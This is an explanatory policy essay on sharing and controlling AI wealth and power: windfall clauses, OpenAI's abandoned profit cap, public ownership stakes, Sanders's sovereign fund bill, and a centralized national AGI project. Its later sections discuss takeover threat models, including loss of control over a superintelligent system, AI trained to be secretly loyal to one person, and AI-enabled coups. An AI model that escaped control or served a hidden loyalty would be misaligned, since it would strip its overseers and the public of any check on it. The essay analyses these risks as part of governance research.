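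In *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, part of a project he shelved in 2023, law student John Bridge considered what a court would do under English law if a firm broke the agreement. The case is easy if the firm earns the windfall and then refuses to pay, because the charity can claim a definite sum. It is much harder if the firm breaks the agreement earlier, for example by selling its most promising system to a company that never signed.

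The usual remedy for a broken contract is damages, which should put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its word. However, an English court ignores losses it considers "remote speculation". The charity would have to persuade a judge that unfinished software was going to earn more than 1 percent of the world's output, and the firm may have hidden the evidence. If the judge wasn't persuaded, the charity would get very little.

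The charity could instead ask for specific performance, a court order requiring the firm to do what the contract says. English courts will not grant this order if it would force the firm to break a contract with a buyer who acted in good faith, if the original promise was purely a gift, or if they think damages are good enough. A sale to a good-faith buyer could therefore leave the charity with only a weak claim for damages.

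Bridge concluded that a rational firm would usually default. For example, if a firm owes $100 billion, thinks it has a 30 percent chance of losing in court, and expects to spend $5 billion on the case, defaulting would cost it $35 billion on average, $65 billion less than paying what it owes.

O'Keefe and colleagues had already considered a sale of this kind. They argued that the seller would gain nothing, because the price would count as profit under the clause. But under their own brackets, with world output at $120 trillion, a laboratory that sold its technology for $1 trillion would owe less than $9 billion. If the technology later produced a windfall, the buyer would owe nothing.

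Bridge suggested several fixes. A panel of experts, rather than a judge, could estimate the chance of a windfall, although the firm would push for skeptics on the panel. The contract could state that both sides regard a windfall as a real possibility, but he thought a court would more likely than not strike this out as a penalty. The charity could give something in return for the promise, so that the promise is no longer a gift. The firm could also pay in a special class of shares, since English courts are more willing to order a firm to hand over something unique.

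Shares look like the best of these, because a charity that already holds them doesn't need to prove that a windfall is coming. O'Keefe and colleagues also proposed giving the charity an ownership stake, partly to make enforcement easier. A clause with such a stake resembles a public wealth fund, which holds shares from the beginning. Bridge thought none of his repairs was foolproof, and he recommended an experienced barrister's opinion. His analysis covers one legal system, so a contract under another country's law might be easier to enforce.

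### What became of the idea

In 2019 O'Keefe said his team had pitched the clause informally at a few places and received "generally positive reactions". Nothing suggests that those conversations led anyone to sign it.

One payout scheme in the 2020 report, similar to a universal basic income, was called the Windfall Trust. An organization now has the same name. According to Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust*, the organization set out to build a social safety net for anyone in the world who lost their job to AI. It has since moved toward policy advice. CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown*, a podcast with the Trust's founder, describes it as a "policy accelerator" that prepares governments for AI's effects on the economy.

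The Windfall Trust has published a collection of policy options, and its *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents them as a starting point for governments that have no plan. The Trust also helped run a two-day workshop in Washington in July 2026. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* reports that 46 leaders attended, some of them from frontier laboratories. In August the Trust won one of 14 grants from OpenAI to expand its working groups on economic policy in the United States, Britain, Canada, the European Union and Latin America. The 14 projects share $1 million and up to $1 million more in credits for OpenAI's services, according to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

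This work is useful, but none of it commits a laboratory to pay anything. *Brief #12*, an issue of the Windfall Trust's newsletter, also covers proposals for governments to take stakes in AI companies.

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI went further than any signatory of a windfall clause by writing a limit on investors' profits into its own structure. When it began taking investors' money in 2019, it capped first-round returns at 100 times the investment. An investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later investors.

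The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had changed its rules so that its profit cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. At that pace, the cap would reach about 250 times the investment by 2030 and more than 1,500 times by 2040.

OpenAI then abandoned the cap. On October 28, 2025, it completed a recapitalization that gave investors ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The announcement, *Built to benefit everyone* by board chair Taylor (2025), doesn't mention the cap. It states that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, "remains in control" and holds a stake worth about $130 billion.

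The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, had agreed not to object after OpenAI accepted 20 terms. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee, compares the old structure with OpenAI's first proposal and the final result. Its main findings are these:

| | Structure from 2019 to 2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Result in October 2025 |
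|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's financial interest | About 2% of the equity, by a 2023 report, and all profits above the caps | Perhaps 9–19% of the equity | 26% of the equity and a right to more shares if their value rises tenfold within 15 years |
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's control | Full control of management | None | Appoints directors, can remove them, and must approve safety and security decisions |
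| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Oversight by attorneys general | Yes, through the nonprofit | No | Yes, over the nonprofit's remaining powers and the 20 terms |

The terms are strongest on safety. A committee of the nonprofit's board can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, even one that passes the company's own risk thresholds. When directors make safety decisions, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests. But nearly all the same people sit on the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, which weakens these protections. Not For Private Gain raised concerns that they would struggle to keep their two roles apart, and that part-time directors without their own staff could not effectively supervise a company of thousands.

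Whether the public did well financially depends on how much OpenAI pays out. Suppose the old caps had let investors and employees take out $1 trillion in total (OpenAI has not disclosed the real figure). If the company pays out $1 trillion, the nonprofit gets $260 billion under the new arrangement, compared with about $20 billion under the old one. The nonprofit gets the same amount under both arrangements if the total payout is roughly $1.3 trillion. If OpenAI pays out $10 trillion, the nonprofit gets $2.6 trillion instead of about $9 trillion, though the additional shares would narrow that gap by an unknown amount. The nonprofit gave up most of an extreme windfall, which was the reason for having a cap, in exchange for a larger share of ordinary success.

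Not For Private Gain raised another problem with the additional shares. The nonprofit can halt a release, but it receives the shares only if the share price rises tenfold in 15 years, which gives it a financial reason to let releases go ahead.

### Whether competition for capital ended the cap

In a May 2025 letter, Sam Altman said that OpenAI's capped-profit structure had made sense when one AGI effort might dominate, but not in "a world of many great AGI companies". This explanation is incomplete, because if competition held down OpenAI's profits, its investors would never reach the cap, and keeping it would cost them nothing.

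The cap more likely became a problem because it could now limit investors' returns. The foundation's 26 percent stake implies that OpenAI was worth about $500 billion in October 2025. Ignoring dilution from new shares, anyone who invested when it was worth less than $5 billion would have reached a 100-fold return on paper. New investors also had bargaining power, since they could take their money to rivals that offered uncapped shares. Those in two recent rounds had reportedly won the right to reclaim $26.6 billion if OpenAI did not free itself from nonprofit control by certain deadlines.

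O'Keefe and colleagues warned in 2020 that investors might prefer firms that had not signed a windfall clause. They tentatively proposed letting a signatory issue new shares with a claim on profits ahead of the charity's. This would make fundraising easier, but each new issue would lower the priority of the charity's claim.

Competition for capital probably ended the profit cap, though the evidence is circumstantial. Nobody outside the negotiations knows how hard investors pushed against the cap itself, rather than against the nonprofit's control or a structure that would have complicated a public share sale.

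If this is right, a laboratory that limits its profits alone is poorly placed to keep the limit, because it needs the most money just when the limit begins to cost investors something. Legal backing helps. OpenAI could not drop its cap without satisfying two attorneys general, which took nearly a year and forced it to give up much of its first proposal. But the attorneys general allowed the cap to be removed and bargained for safety powers instead, and a charity that held a windfall clause might make a similar trade. A limit on every laboratory would leave investors with no uncapped rival to fund, but it would require either a law or a contract that every laboratory signed, and OpenAI's cap had neither.

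Anthropic has never had a comparable cap. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust affects how the company is governed but doesn't limit what shareholders may earn. The windfall clause, by contrast, deals only with who should benefit from advanced AI, and O'Keefe and colleagues deliberately left open who should control it. In the race model, directors chosen by the Trust might pick a higher safety level than shareholders would, but the Trust doesn't change the size of the prize for winning.

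## Public ownership stakes and wealth funds

Under a public ownership stake, a government or a fund acting for its citizens owns shares in AI companies. The public would hold its share from the start, unlike a charity that is owed money under a windfall clause. A legislature can also force companies to hand over shares, whereas a windfall clause needs their consent. Shares may also carry votes, which would let the public influence a company's decisions as well as collect some of its earnings.

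Several versions of this idea circulated in Washington in 2026. OpenAI suggested a national fund and then reportedly offered the government a 5 percent stake in the company. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half of every large AI company. The Trump administration discussed taking stakes but did not settle how to do it.

### OpenAI's proposals

In April 2026 OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a paper of policy ideas for an economy transformed by superintelligence. One idea was a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen, including those with no investments, a stake in AI-driven growth. The fund could make long-term investments in AI companies and in other businesses that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens.

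The paper leaves open who would pay for this. According to the paper, policymakers and AI companies "should work together to determine how to best seed the Fund" (quoted in Thubron (2026), *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*). The companies could donate shares, Congress could tax the companies, or the Treasury could borrow money and buy shares at the market price, in which case the companies would give up nothing. OpenAI called its ideas "early and exploratory". Its parent charity, the OpenAI Foundation, hopes to help clarify who would finance and run such funds (*Economic Futures in the Age of AI*).

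OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* lists the fund under shared prosperity, not as a safety measure, and puts audits, incident reports and plans for containing dangerous models under a separate heading.

Futurism objected that the fund would tie people's welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* compared it to enrolling every citizen in a generative AI mutual fund. A fund that also owned many ordinary businesses would be less exposed than these criticisms suggest, although a crash in AI shares would probably lower the value of many of its other holdings too.

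In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake and had proposed that other American AI companies do the same, according to GMA News' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration a 5% stake, FT reports*. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) based its $42.6 billion figure on OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion. Divided among about 342 million Americans, the stake would be worth $125 each. If a fund paid out 5 percent of that every year, each person would get about $6 a year.

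### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on June 18, 2026. The bill would create a sovereign wealth fund, which is an investment fund owned by a government, through a 50 percent tax on large AI companies, payable in newly issued shares. A company with one billion shares would issue another billion and give them to the Treasury for the fund. Existing shareholders would keep their shares but own only half the company. The new shares would have to match the old ones class by class, so founders couldn't outvote the fund by holding a special class with extra votes.

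The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI data centers, chips and other computing equipment, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10^25 operations. It would cover Nvidia as well as the AI laboratories. Because the threshold depends on revenue, a laboratory that had trained a dangerous frontier model but not yet sold anything would owe nothing.

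Sanders describes the tax as one-time, but whenever a company later issued shares to investors or employees, it would have to give the fund an equal number. Suppose a company worth $100 billion, half of which the fund already owns, raises $10 billion by selling new shares. The company is now worth $110 billion and the fund still owns half, so the fund has gained $5 billion without paying anything, at the expense of the earlier private shareholders. Companies would probably borrow more to avoid this. For laboratories that depend on selling shares, the higher cost of capital might slow development more than any vote by the fund.

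Seven commissioners would run the fund. The president would appoint them, with the Senate's consent, from lists submitted by the Senate majority leader (for four seats) and the Speaker of the House (for three). No more than four could belong to the same party. They would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

The commissioners would vote the fund's shares and elect as many directors as possible to each company's board. With half the votes, the fund could block any proposal that needs a majority. It couldn't pass one if every other shareholder voted against it, but many shareholders don't vote, so the fund would usually win. The commissioners and their directors would pursue worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Nobody could sue those directors for putting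 these goals ahead of profit.

A summary from Sanders's office, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, describes the lists of candidates as bipartisan and one seat as representing AI safety expertise. But under the bill, the leaders of the majority in each chamber would write the lists, and the AI seat would require only experience in developing, deploying or governing AI. A former AI laboratory executive could fill it two years after leaving the company.

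The bill would also give companies 90 days to separate AI from their other business, so that the public would own half of only the AI business. Alphabet would have to split Google's AI work from its search engine, which seems impossible to do well in three months. The new AI company could not share directors or form joint ventures with firms outside AI, and a firm with other business could not hold it. Read literally, this would force Amazon and Alphabet to give up their stakes in Anthropic.

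### Whether the dividend adds up

Sanders's office estimates in its summary that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that an annual dividend of 5 percent could pay every American more than $1,000. That dividend would total $350 billion, or about $1,020 per person, before the fund's running costs. The bill also allows Congress to spend the money on health care, education or housing, which would reduce the payments.

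Finding the $350 billion is much harder. Sanders said it would come from company dividends and acknowledged that many AI firms are not profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Private shareholders would own the other half of each company and receive the same dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion in total. At Anthropic's offer-price valuation of about $1.5 trillion, a 5 percent dividend would cost the company $75 billion a year, more than its annual revenue at its third-quarter rate.

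Sanders told AP that the public would not lose any money even if the AI bubble burst, which is right in the sense that the public would pay nothing for the shares. But people and programs that relied on the payments could lose them, and technology shares can fall quickly. The US government bought about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion in 2025. In 2026 the stake's value rose to as much as $61 billion, then fell to about $41 billion after a few weeks of heavy selling, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*.

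### The reception in Washington

Trump was interested in public stakes before Sanders introduced his bill. In early June he told reporters that the public could become "a partner with the companies", as Dlouhy, Hordern and Ghaffary reported in *Trump signals interest in US govt holding stakes in leading AI companies*. Sam Altman had suggested government stakes to the Trump administration in early 2025.

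Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares in Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund, according to Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*. The choice affects control as well as distribution, because a fund can vote all its shares together, while the owners of millions of small accounts would probably have little influence on a laboratory.

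Investor.bg's *Тръмп даде сигнал за интерес на правителството към собственост в АІ компании* reported that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI chief, stressed the risks of government ownership. Most of the industry was also unenthusiastic. Semafor reported that executives at Microsoft and Meta had rejected the idea, and one lobbyist doubted that even the companies praising it would make a real effort. Anthropic had written favorably about sovereign wealth funds, but Thubron reported that it was not in talks about handing over shares. Altman met Sanders, and people in the room told AP that the two still disagreed widely on the size of the stake. Sanders saw an offer of around 5 percent as a way to buy off the public.

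The bill, S. 4825 in the U.S. Senate, has not become law. Roll Call considered it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats will take control in January 2027, but bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it. Trump could also veto it.

The administration has meanwhile bought into many other companies. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, counted stakes in 41, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Trump was also reportedly considering a stake in Nvidia, though he had worried that it might lead to accusations of insider trading against the government. The government acquired its Intel shares under the CHIPS Act, a law that subsidizes American chipmaking, but a deal with the laboratories would probably need a new act of Congress, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump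 administration as its latest investor* (2026).

### Whether a public owner would slow a laboratory

Sanders argues for the bill on grounds of safety as well as distribution. He said of AI in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, which announced the bill, that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". The harms he named were mostly to jobs, privacy and mental health, but a commission that could stop a company from replacing its workers could also block the release of a dangerous model.

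The bill would probably give the public this power at a single laboratory. The fund's directors could oppose a training run or delay a release until testers had finished, and other shareholders could not sue them for the lost profits.

Slowing several laboratories together would be much harder, because the bill forbids the commission to use its votes to coordinate competing companies. The rule is sensible, since an owner with half of every firm could make them all raise their prices. But in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a common owner can lower enmity between its companies because it loses little when one beats another. Under the bill, the commission would own half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic, but voting for the same pause at both might be illegal. Forcing Alphabet to give up its stake in Anthropic could even make those two companies more hostile to each other. An exception for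 votes on safety would solve much of this problem, although it would not affect Chinese developers.

The tax might make the race safer even if the commission never voted, because private owners would keep only half of what they won. In Bova and colleagues' version of the model, the tax is like a pledge of half the prize, and its effect depends on how the owners feel about the recipient. If they resented public ownership, so that d was 0.8 rather than 0.2, the leader's safety level in the earlier example would rise only to 0.36 instead of 0.54.

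The annual payments would give the public a reason to oppose a slowdown. They would equal 5 percent of the fund's market value, so they would rise and fall with AI share prices. If a long pause halved the fund's value, each American would lose about $510 a year. The commissioners have fixed terms and might accept that loss, but members of Congress would have to run for reelection.

A government already has some interest in AI companies' growth because it taxes their profits, at 21 percent in the United States. A 5 percent stake in OpenAI would add very little to a federal budget of about $7 trillion, but the conflict of interest could still matter. When OpenAI discussed the stake, the White House was deciding when the company could widely release its most powerful models, and Axios pointed out that the government would have a "vested interest" in those decisions. A stake without votes or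 board seats would give the government a reason to approve releases but no new power to stop them. The government might also favor OpenAI over rivals it had no stake in. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute compared a government that owns shares in companies it regulates to a referee with a personal stake in the teams.

Norway's sovereign wealth fund, one of the precedents Sanders cites, largely avoids this problem. It invests only abroad, and it may hold no more than 10 percent of a company's voting shares. Norway therefore has little reason to regulate domestic companies leniently to protect the fund, but it has little control over the companies the fund invests in. The fund in OpenAI's April proposal would probably work similarly if it spread its money widely. Its payments would depend less on AI, and it might own too little of any laboratory to slow it down.

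A fund is more likely to favor caution if it has enough votes to block a decision, is allowed to apply one safety rule to every laboratory, and makes payments that don't rise with AI share prices. Sanders's bill meets only the first condition. A government can also get a veto without a large financial stake. In 2025 the Trump administration obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that lets it block some corporate decisions. A similar share in each laboratory, limited to safety decisions, could let a government stop a release without giving it dividends to protect. Such a share would not spread the wealth from AI, which is the main purpose of OpenAI's fund and half the purpose of Sanders's.

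## A single national project

A single national project would end competition between the AI laboratories within a country. One organization, directed by the government, would do all the frontier work, and the laboratories would either join it or stop training frontier models. A golden share, by contrast, would let a government stop certain decisions at laboratories that otherwise went on competing. Supporters of a national project often compare it to the Manhattan Project, the secret American program that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War.

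The best-known advocate is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In one of the essays, "The Project", he predicted that the US government would be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He thought it insane to leave superintelligence to a startup, which he compared to letting Uber improvise the development of atomic bombs.

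### What a merger could do for safety

The simplest argument for merging laboratories is that they would no longer race each other. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, when no team knows any team's capability, safety depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity. Suppose three American laboratories and one Chinese laboratory compete with an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 1. The risk of disaster is 50 percent. If the three American laboratories merge and nothing else changes, the risk falls to zero, which is as unrealistic here as it was in the earlier table. But if the merger alarms China and enmity doubles to 1, the risk returns to 50 percent.

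A merged project might also be harder to steal from. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. A careless rival who stole them could use the model without the developer's safety precautions. Aschenbrenner doubted that any private company could withstand a full effort by Chinese intelligence. He argued that security would require extreme vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, as well as physical protection for data centers that only a government can provide. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that all the American frontier laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party already has access to them.

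A project with a secure lead could slow down without being overtaken. Aschenbrenner wrote that the West might want to "spend some of our lead" on solving safety problems, which separate laboratories could do only by coordinating. He imagined officials wondering whether to delay a training run by three months because of ambiguous safety measurements, just as they learned that China had stolen the weights and was racing ahead. He thought regulation would be too slow for such decisions, but admitted he wasn't confident that a government project would handle them competently.

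### Safety or beating China

In that example the officials want the lead for two reasons, safety and beating China. Both reasons support the same project at the start, but they may require opposite decisions later, when the models become dangerous. A government that wants the lead for safety has to be willing to use it up, while one that mainly wants to beat China will try to keep it.

The official American proposal aimed to beat China to AGI. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The USCC chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) recommends that Congress let the government sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and give the project's supplies a high defense priority. The recommendation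 doesn't mention safety or call for merging the companies' efforts, and paying several companies to hurry could make the domestic race worse. The chapter also finds that the United States is ahead of China in AI models, advanced chips and total computing power. Axios (2025), which interviewed two of the commissioners, reported that there was broad support in both parties for outcompeting China, and that neither Congress nor the Trump administration planned much regulation.

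In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) shared the commission's goal but argued that a secret military program would destroy public trust in AI and start a race that China might win, because China builds power plants and other infrastructure much faster. They preferred a public, civilian program like Apollo, which spread its technology through the economy. They put the annual cost of either program at about 0.4 percent of US economic output, or about $100 billion today. That is not much money in the current industry, since the bills that Anthropic alone must pay within a year equal about 70 percent of it.

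A project designed around safety would need different rules. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, took no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development, but interviewed experts about how to make such a project less dangerous. The result was seven features, which mostly settle who must be told about a risk and who can stop the work:

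- Technical staff report to the leadership at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows a capability on an agreed list. Staff who disagree with a decision get a formal hearing, with a surrogate to keep them anonymous.
- Both staff and leaders can trigger an emergency pause, and each new stage of development requires a positive case that it is safe.
- A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, approves or rejects new training runs and any wider permissions for AI systems.
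- Internal auditors examine how managers handle risk, while a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint.
- A geopolitics division follows rivals' progress and prepares for crises such as theft of the weights, a military threat or an attempt by insiders to seize power.
- A verification team develops ways to check whether countries are obeying a future agreement to limit AI.
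- A plan for automated research sets limits on the authority of AI systems that help with the work, with more human oversight as the research speeds up.

The reporting system has a promising precedent in a channel for urgent intelligence that the US government set up in 1959. In its first year, the channel cut the time a critical message took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. But fast reporting only helps if leaders are prepared to act on bad news. Hastings-Woodhouse wanted them to keep the option of giving up the quick pursuit of AGI altogether, which would be very hard in a program that Congress had created to win a race.

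Aschenbrenner has both motives. He would end competition between American companies, but he takes competition between the United States and China for granted. He also calls his main claim descriptive and the project inevitable. The critics say people in AI safety talk about the race itself in the same way. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* questions his prediction by asking which difficult step the United States could stop China from copying. Software that helps a model carry out tasks is easy to copy, because a startup can build it with a few engineers in a few months. Chips and huge data centers are harder to copy, but a government can restrict chip exports without merging any laboratories.

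### From soft control to full nationalization

Full nationalization means that the government owns the laboratories. "Soft" nationalization means that it gains control of them through regulation, contracts and security rules, usually a step at a time. The difference is one of degree, because most of the available measures come in mild and strong forms:

| What the government controls | Mild form | Strong form |
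|---|---|---|
| Management | Monitoring a laboratory's operations | Directing them day to day |
| Research | Cybersecurity rules | Classifying the results as secret |
| Staff | Limits on working for rival countries | Requiring researchers to work for the government |
| Customers | Reports on who they are | A ban on selling to some of them |
| Computing power | Influence over who gets chips | Deciding how much each laboratory may use |
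| Shares | A minority stake | A controlling stake |

A government that used every measure in the last column except the controlling stake would run the industry without owning it. Aschenbrenner expected something like this, which he compared to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He imagined a joint venture between the government, the laboratories and the big cloud companies.

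The law may already allow much of this. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the president control how essential materials and services are distributed and compel companies to accept national defense contracts. The government could reserve the necessary chips for its own project, which would in effect ban frontier training everywhere else. People disagree about whether a president could do this without approval from Congress or the courts.

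Buying the laboratories would be much harder. OpenAI and Anthropic alone would cost about $2.35 trillion, a third of the annual federal budget, based on OpenAI's March 2026 valuation and Anthropic's offer price. Google and Meta have built AI into the rest of their businesses, so the government would have to separate it out or buy far more than it wanted. These obstacles make full nationalization unlikely while officials regard AI as one important industry among many, but they would matter much less if the government believed a laboratory was about to build a superintelligence.

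### Whether one project is safer than several

The research organization Forethought compared a single project with several in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It tentatively concluded that centralizing would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. It was more certain that strong confidence in favor of centralizing is unjustified.

Forethought expects a merger to reduce racing among Western companies, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project might still compete. Regulation could also restrain companies that stay separate. Competition sometimes helps safety, as when companies look for faults in each other's models or publish safety research to appear more responsible.

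The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling all the chips might give the United States a bigger lead and so more time to pause. But a merged project would be more bureaucratic and might produce fewer new ideas. China might centralize its own work in response, or try to slow the project down, for example by blockading Taiwan. If politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they might find it harder to pause at the crucial moment.

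In the race model, a bigger lead doesn't always make the leader safer. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity. A leader with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.6. If a merger raises the lead to 0.5 but also raises enmity to 1, the safety level falls to 0.5.

A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more resources to defend them with, but it would also be a more valuable target, so attacks might come earlier and be more serious. Forethought suspects that a merger would do more to keep model weights from less capable thieves than from China, which has the skill to keep trying and would have more reason to do so. It also thinks the government could protect several companies or require them to protect themselves. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that stopping determined states from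 stealing weights may be impossible without government help. This finding is a good argument for government help, but it doesn't show that the laboratories need to merge.

Forethought's case against centralizing depends partly on its view that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, is below 10 percent. Someone who thinks the chance is much higher might accept more concentration of power to lower it. That makes sense only if centralizing would lower the risk, which Forethought doubts because it expects the race with China to intensify.

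A single project may also be safer because fewer laboratories would risk causing a catastrophe, an advantage the analysis largely neglects. If three laboratories each build a superintelligence and each has an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 14 percent. If only one laboratory builds it, the risk is 5 percent. The advantage shrinks if the laboratories would all make the same mistake, or if one of them would find a solution and share it with the others. It disappears if the merged project is more rushed than the separate laboratories would have been.

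Forethought also suggests compromises. A central project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then share models slightly behind the best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Alternatively, several companies could continue developing AI but would need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. Either option would keep some of the safety benefits and leave more than one organization with access to powerful AI.

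### The risk of a coup

Forethought worries most that a small group could use AI to seize permanent control. A coup usually requires the help of many people, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom may refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a handful of people might be able to carry out a coup without them.

Forethought argues that a single project makes this easier in several ways. Its leaders would have no competitor nearly as capable, so they could keep the best systems for themselves and would have no commercial reason to sell access. If they trained a system to be secretly loyal to one person, fewer outside experts could discover it. The project would also be closer to the president than any one of several companies would be, so two centers of power would become more like one. Congress could write checks and balances into the project's charter, but Forethought asks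 what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring them. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay named after the ring in Tolkien's novels that corrupts its owners, suggests that having even a few projects would remove much of the danger.

Aschenbrenner argues for government control because the head of a private laboratory might be able to overthrow the US government. He trusts the courts, the constitution and generals who refuse illegal orders more than any company's board. He points out that countries don't give private companies nuclear weapons to keep their governments' nuclear weapons in check. He also suggests that the project's key officials should need Senate confirmation, since Congress as a whole was not told about the original Manhattan Project.

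The nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks, because orders to use nuclear weapons are carried out by people, who can refuse. Aschenbrenner himself notes that a chief executive might not need employees' cooperation for a coup, because AI would have replaced most of them by then. A president with the same systems might not need the cooperation of generals either. Neither private nor public ownership solves this problem unless the AI systems refuse illegal orders and outsiders can check that they would.

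A dispute in early 2026 was a small example of a private company acting as a check on the government. Anthropic had set limits on how the Pentagon could use Claude, its AI model, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth pressed the company to give way. Platformer argued that if Anthropic gave in, nothing would stop the Pentagon from building systems that the company was founded to prevent, because the law placed so few limits on AI. Domestic surveillance was a particular concern, and three labor unions had already sued the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security over alleged AI-powered mass surveillance. In a government project, no separate company could have refused. But a company's refusal is unreliable protection, since its managers can change their minds and the government can look for another supplier.

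### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the premises used to justify a race to superintelligence imply that racing is a mistake. They assume that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. From these assumptions they derive three dangers that a racing country would have to overcome one after another.

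A single national project could lead to war. If an American superintelligence could disable China's nuclear deterrent, China would have a reason to attack the project before it was finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centers and chip factories, hoping to keep the conflict limited. China would not have this reason to attack if it didn't understand what was at stake, but then it wouldn't be racing either. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but a project that large would be very hard to hide. China might also hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would have to be so close that neither side had a lead that would give it time for safety work. The project would also speed up China's own work if China could steal the research, but preventing theft would give China more reason to attack.

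A country that avoided war could still lose control of the AI system it had built. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage would probably require a sudden leap in capability, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. A sudden leap would also leave the least time to learn how to control the system, and losing control of a system able to defeat the world's armies would be disastrous.

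Finally, a country that kept control of its superintelligence might still lose its democracy. Whoever ran the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over fellow citizens as over foreign armies. A project built in a hurry and in secret would also leave little time to design proper limits on their power.

The danger of war is the least certain of the three. Attacking a nuclear power would itself threaten China's survival, so a cautious Chinese government might prefer to negotiate or rely on spies. Katzke and Futerman's evidence includes a war game in which players who had fallen behind regularly started military conflicts, but players don't face the consequences that real leaders do. The link between sudden progress and loss of control is more convincing, though a country could also pull ahead gradually if its rivals lacked chips. Katzke and Futerman consider a gradual lead less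 likely because rivals would see it coming and could intervene.

They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it believed the other would too. They illustrate it with these payoffs:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10 each | United States 0, China 2 |
| United States races | United States 2, China 0 | 1 each |

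If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 10 by holding back too and 2 by racing. If China races, the United States does better by racing too. With these numbers, the United States does better by holding back if the chance that China will hold back is above one in nine, so an inspection system would not need to be perfect.

The payoffs are only illustrative, and the most important is the 2 for racing alone. If it were 8, the United States would need to be more than 33 percent confident that China would hold back before doing so itself. If it were 12, the United States would race even if it fully trusted China, and the situation would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. This payoff depends on how likely loss of control is, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on that. A president who thought the risk was tiny and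 valued American dominance for its own sake might rank winning above mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman can reply that this president no longer cares only about survival, which was one of the premises. They can fairly say that the usual defensive argument for racing doesn't justify a project meant to achieve dominance.

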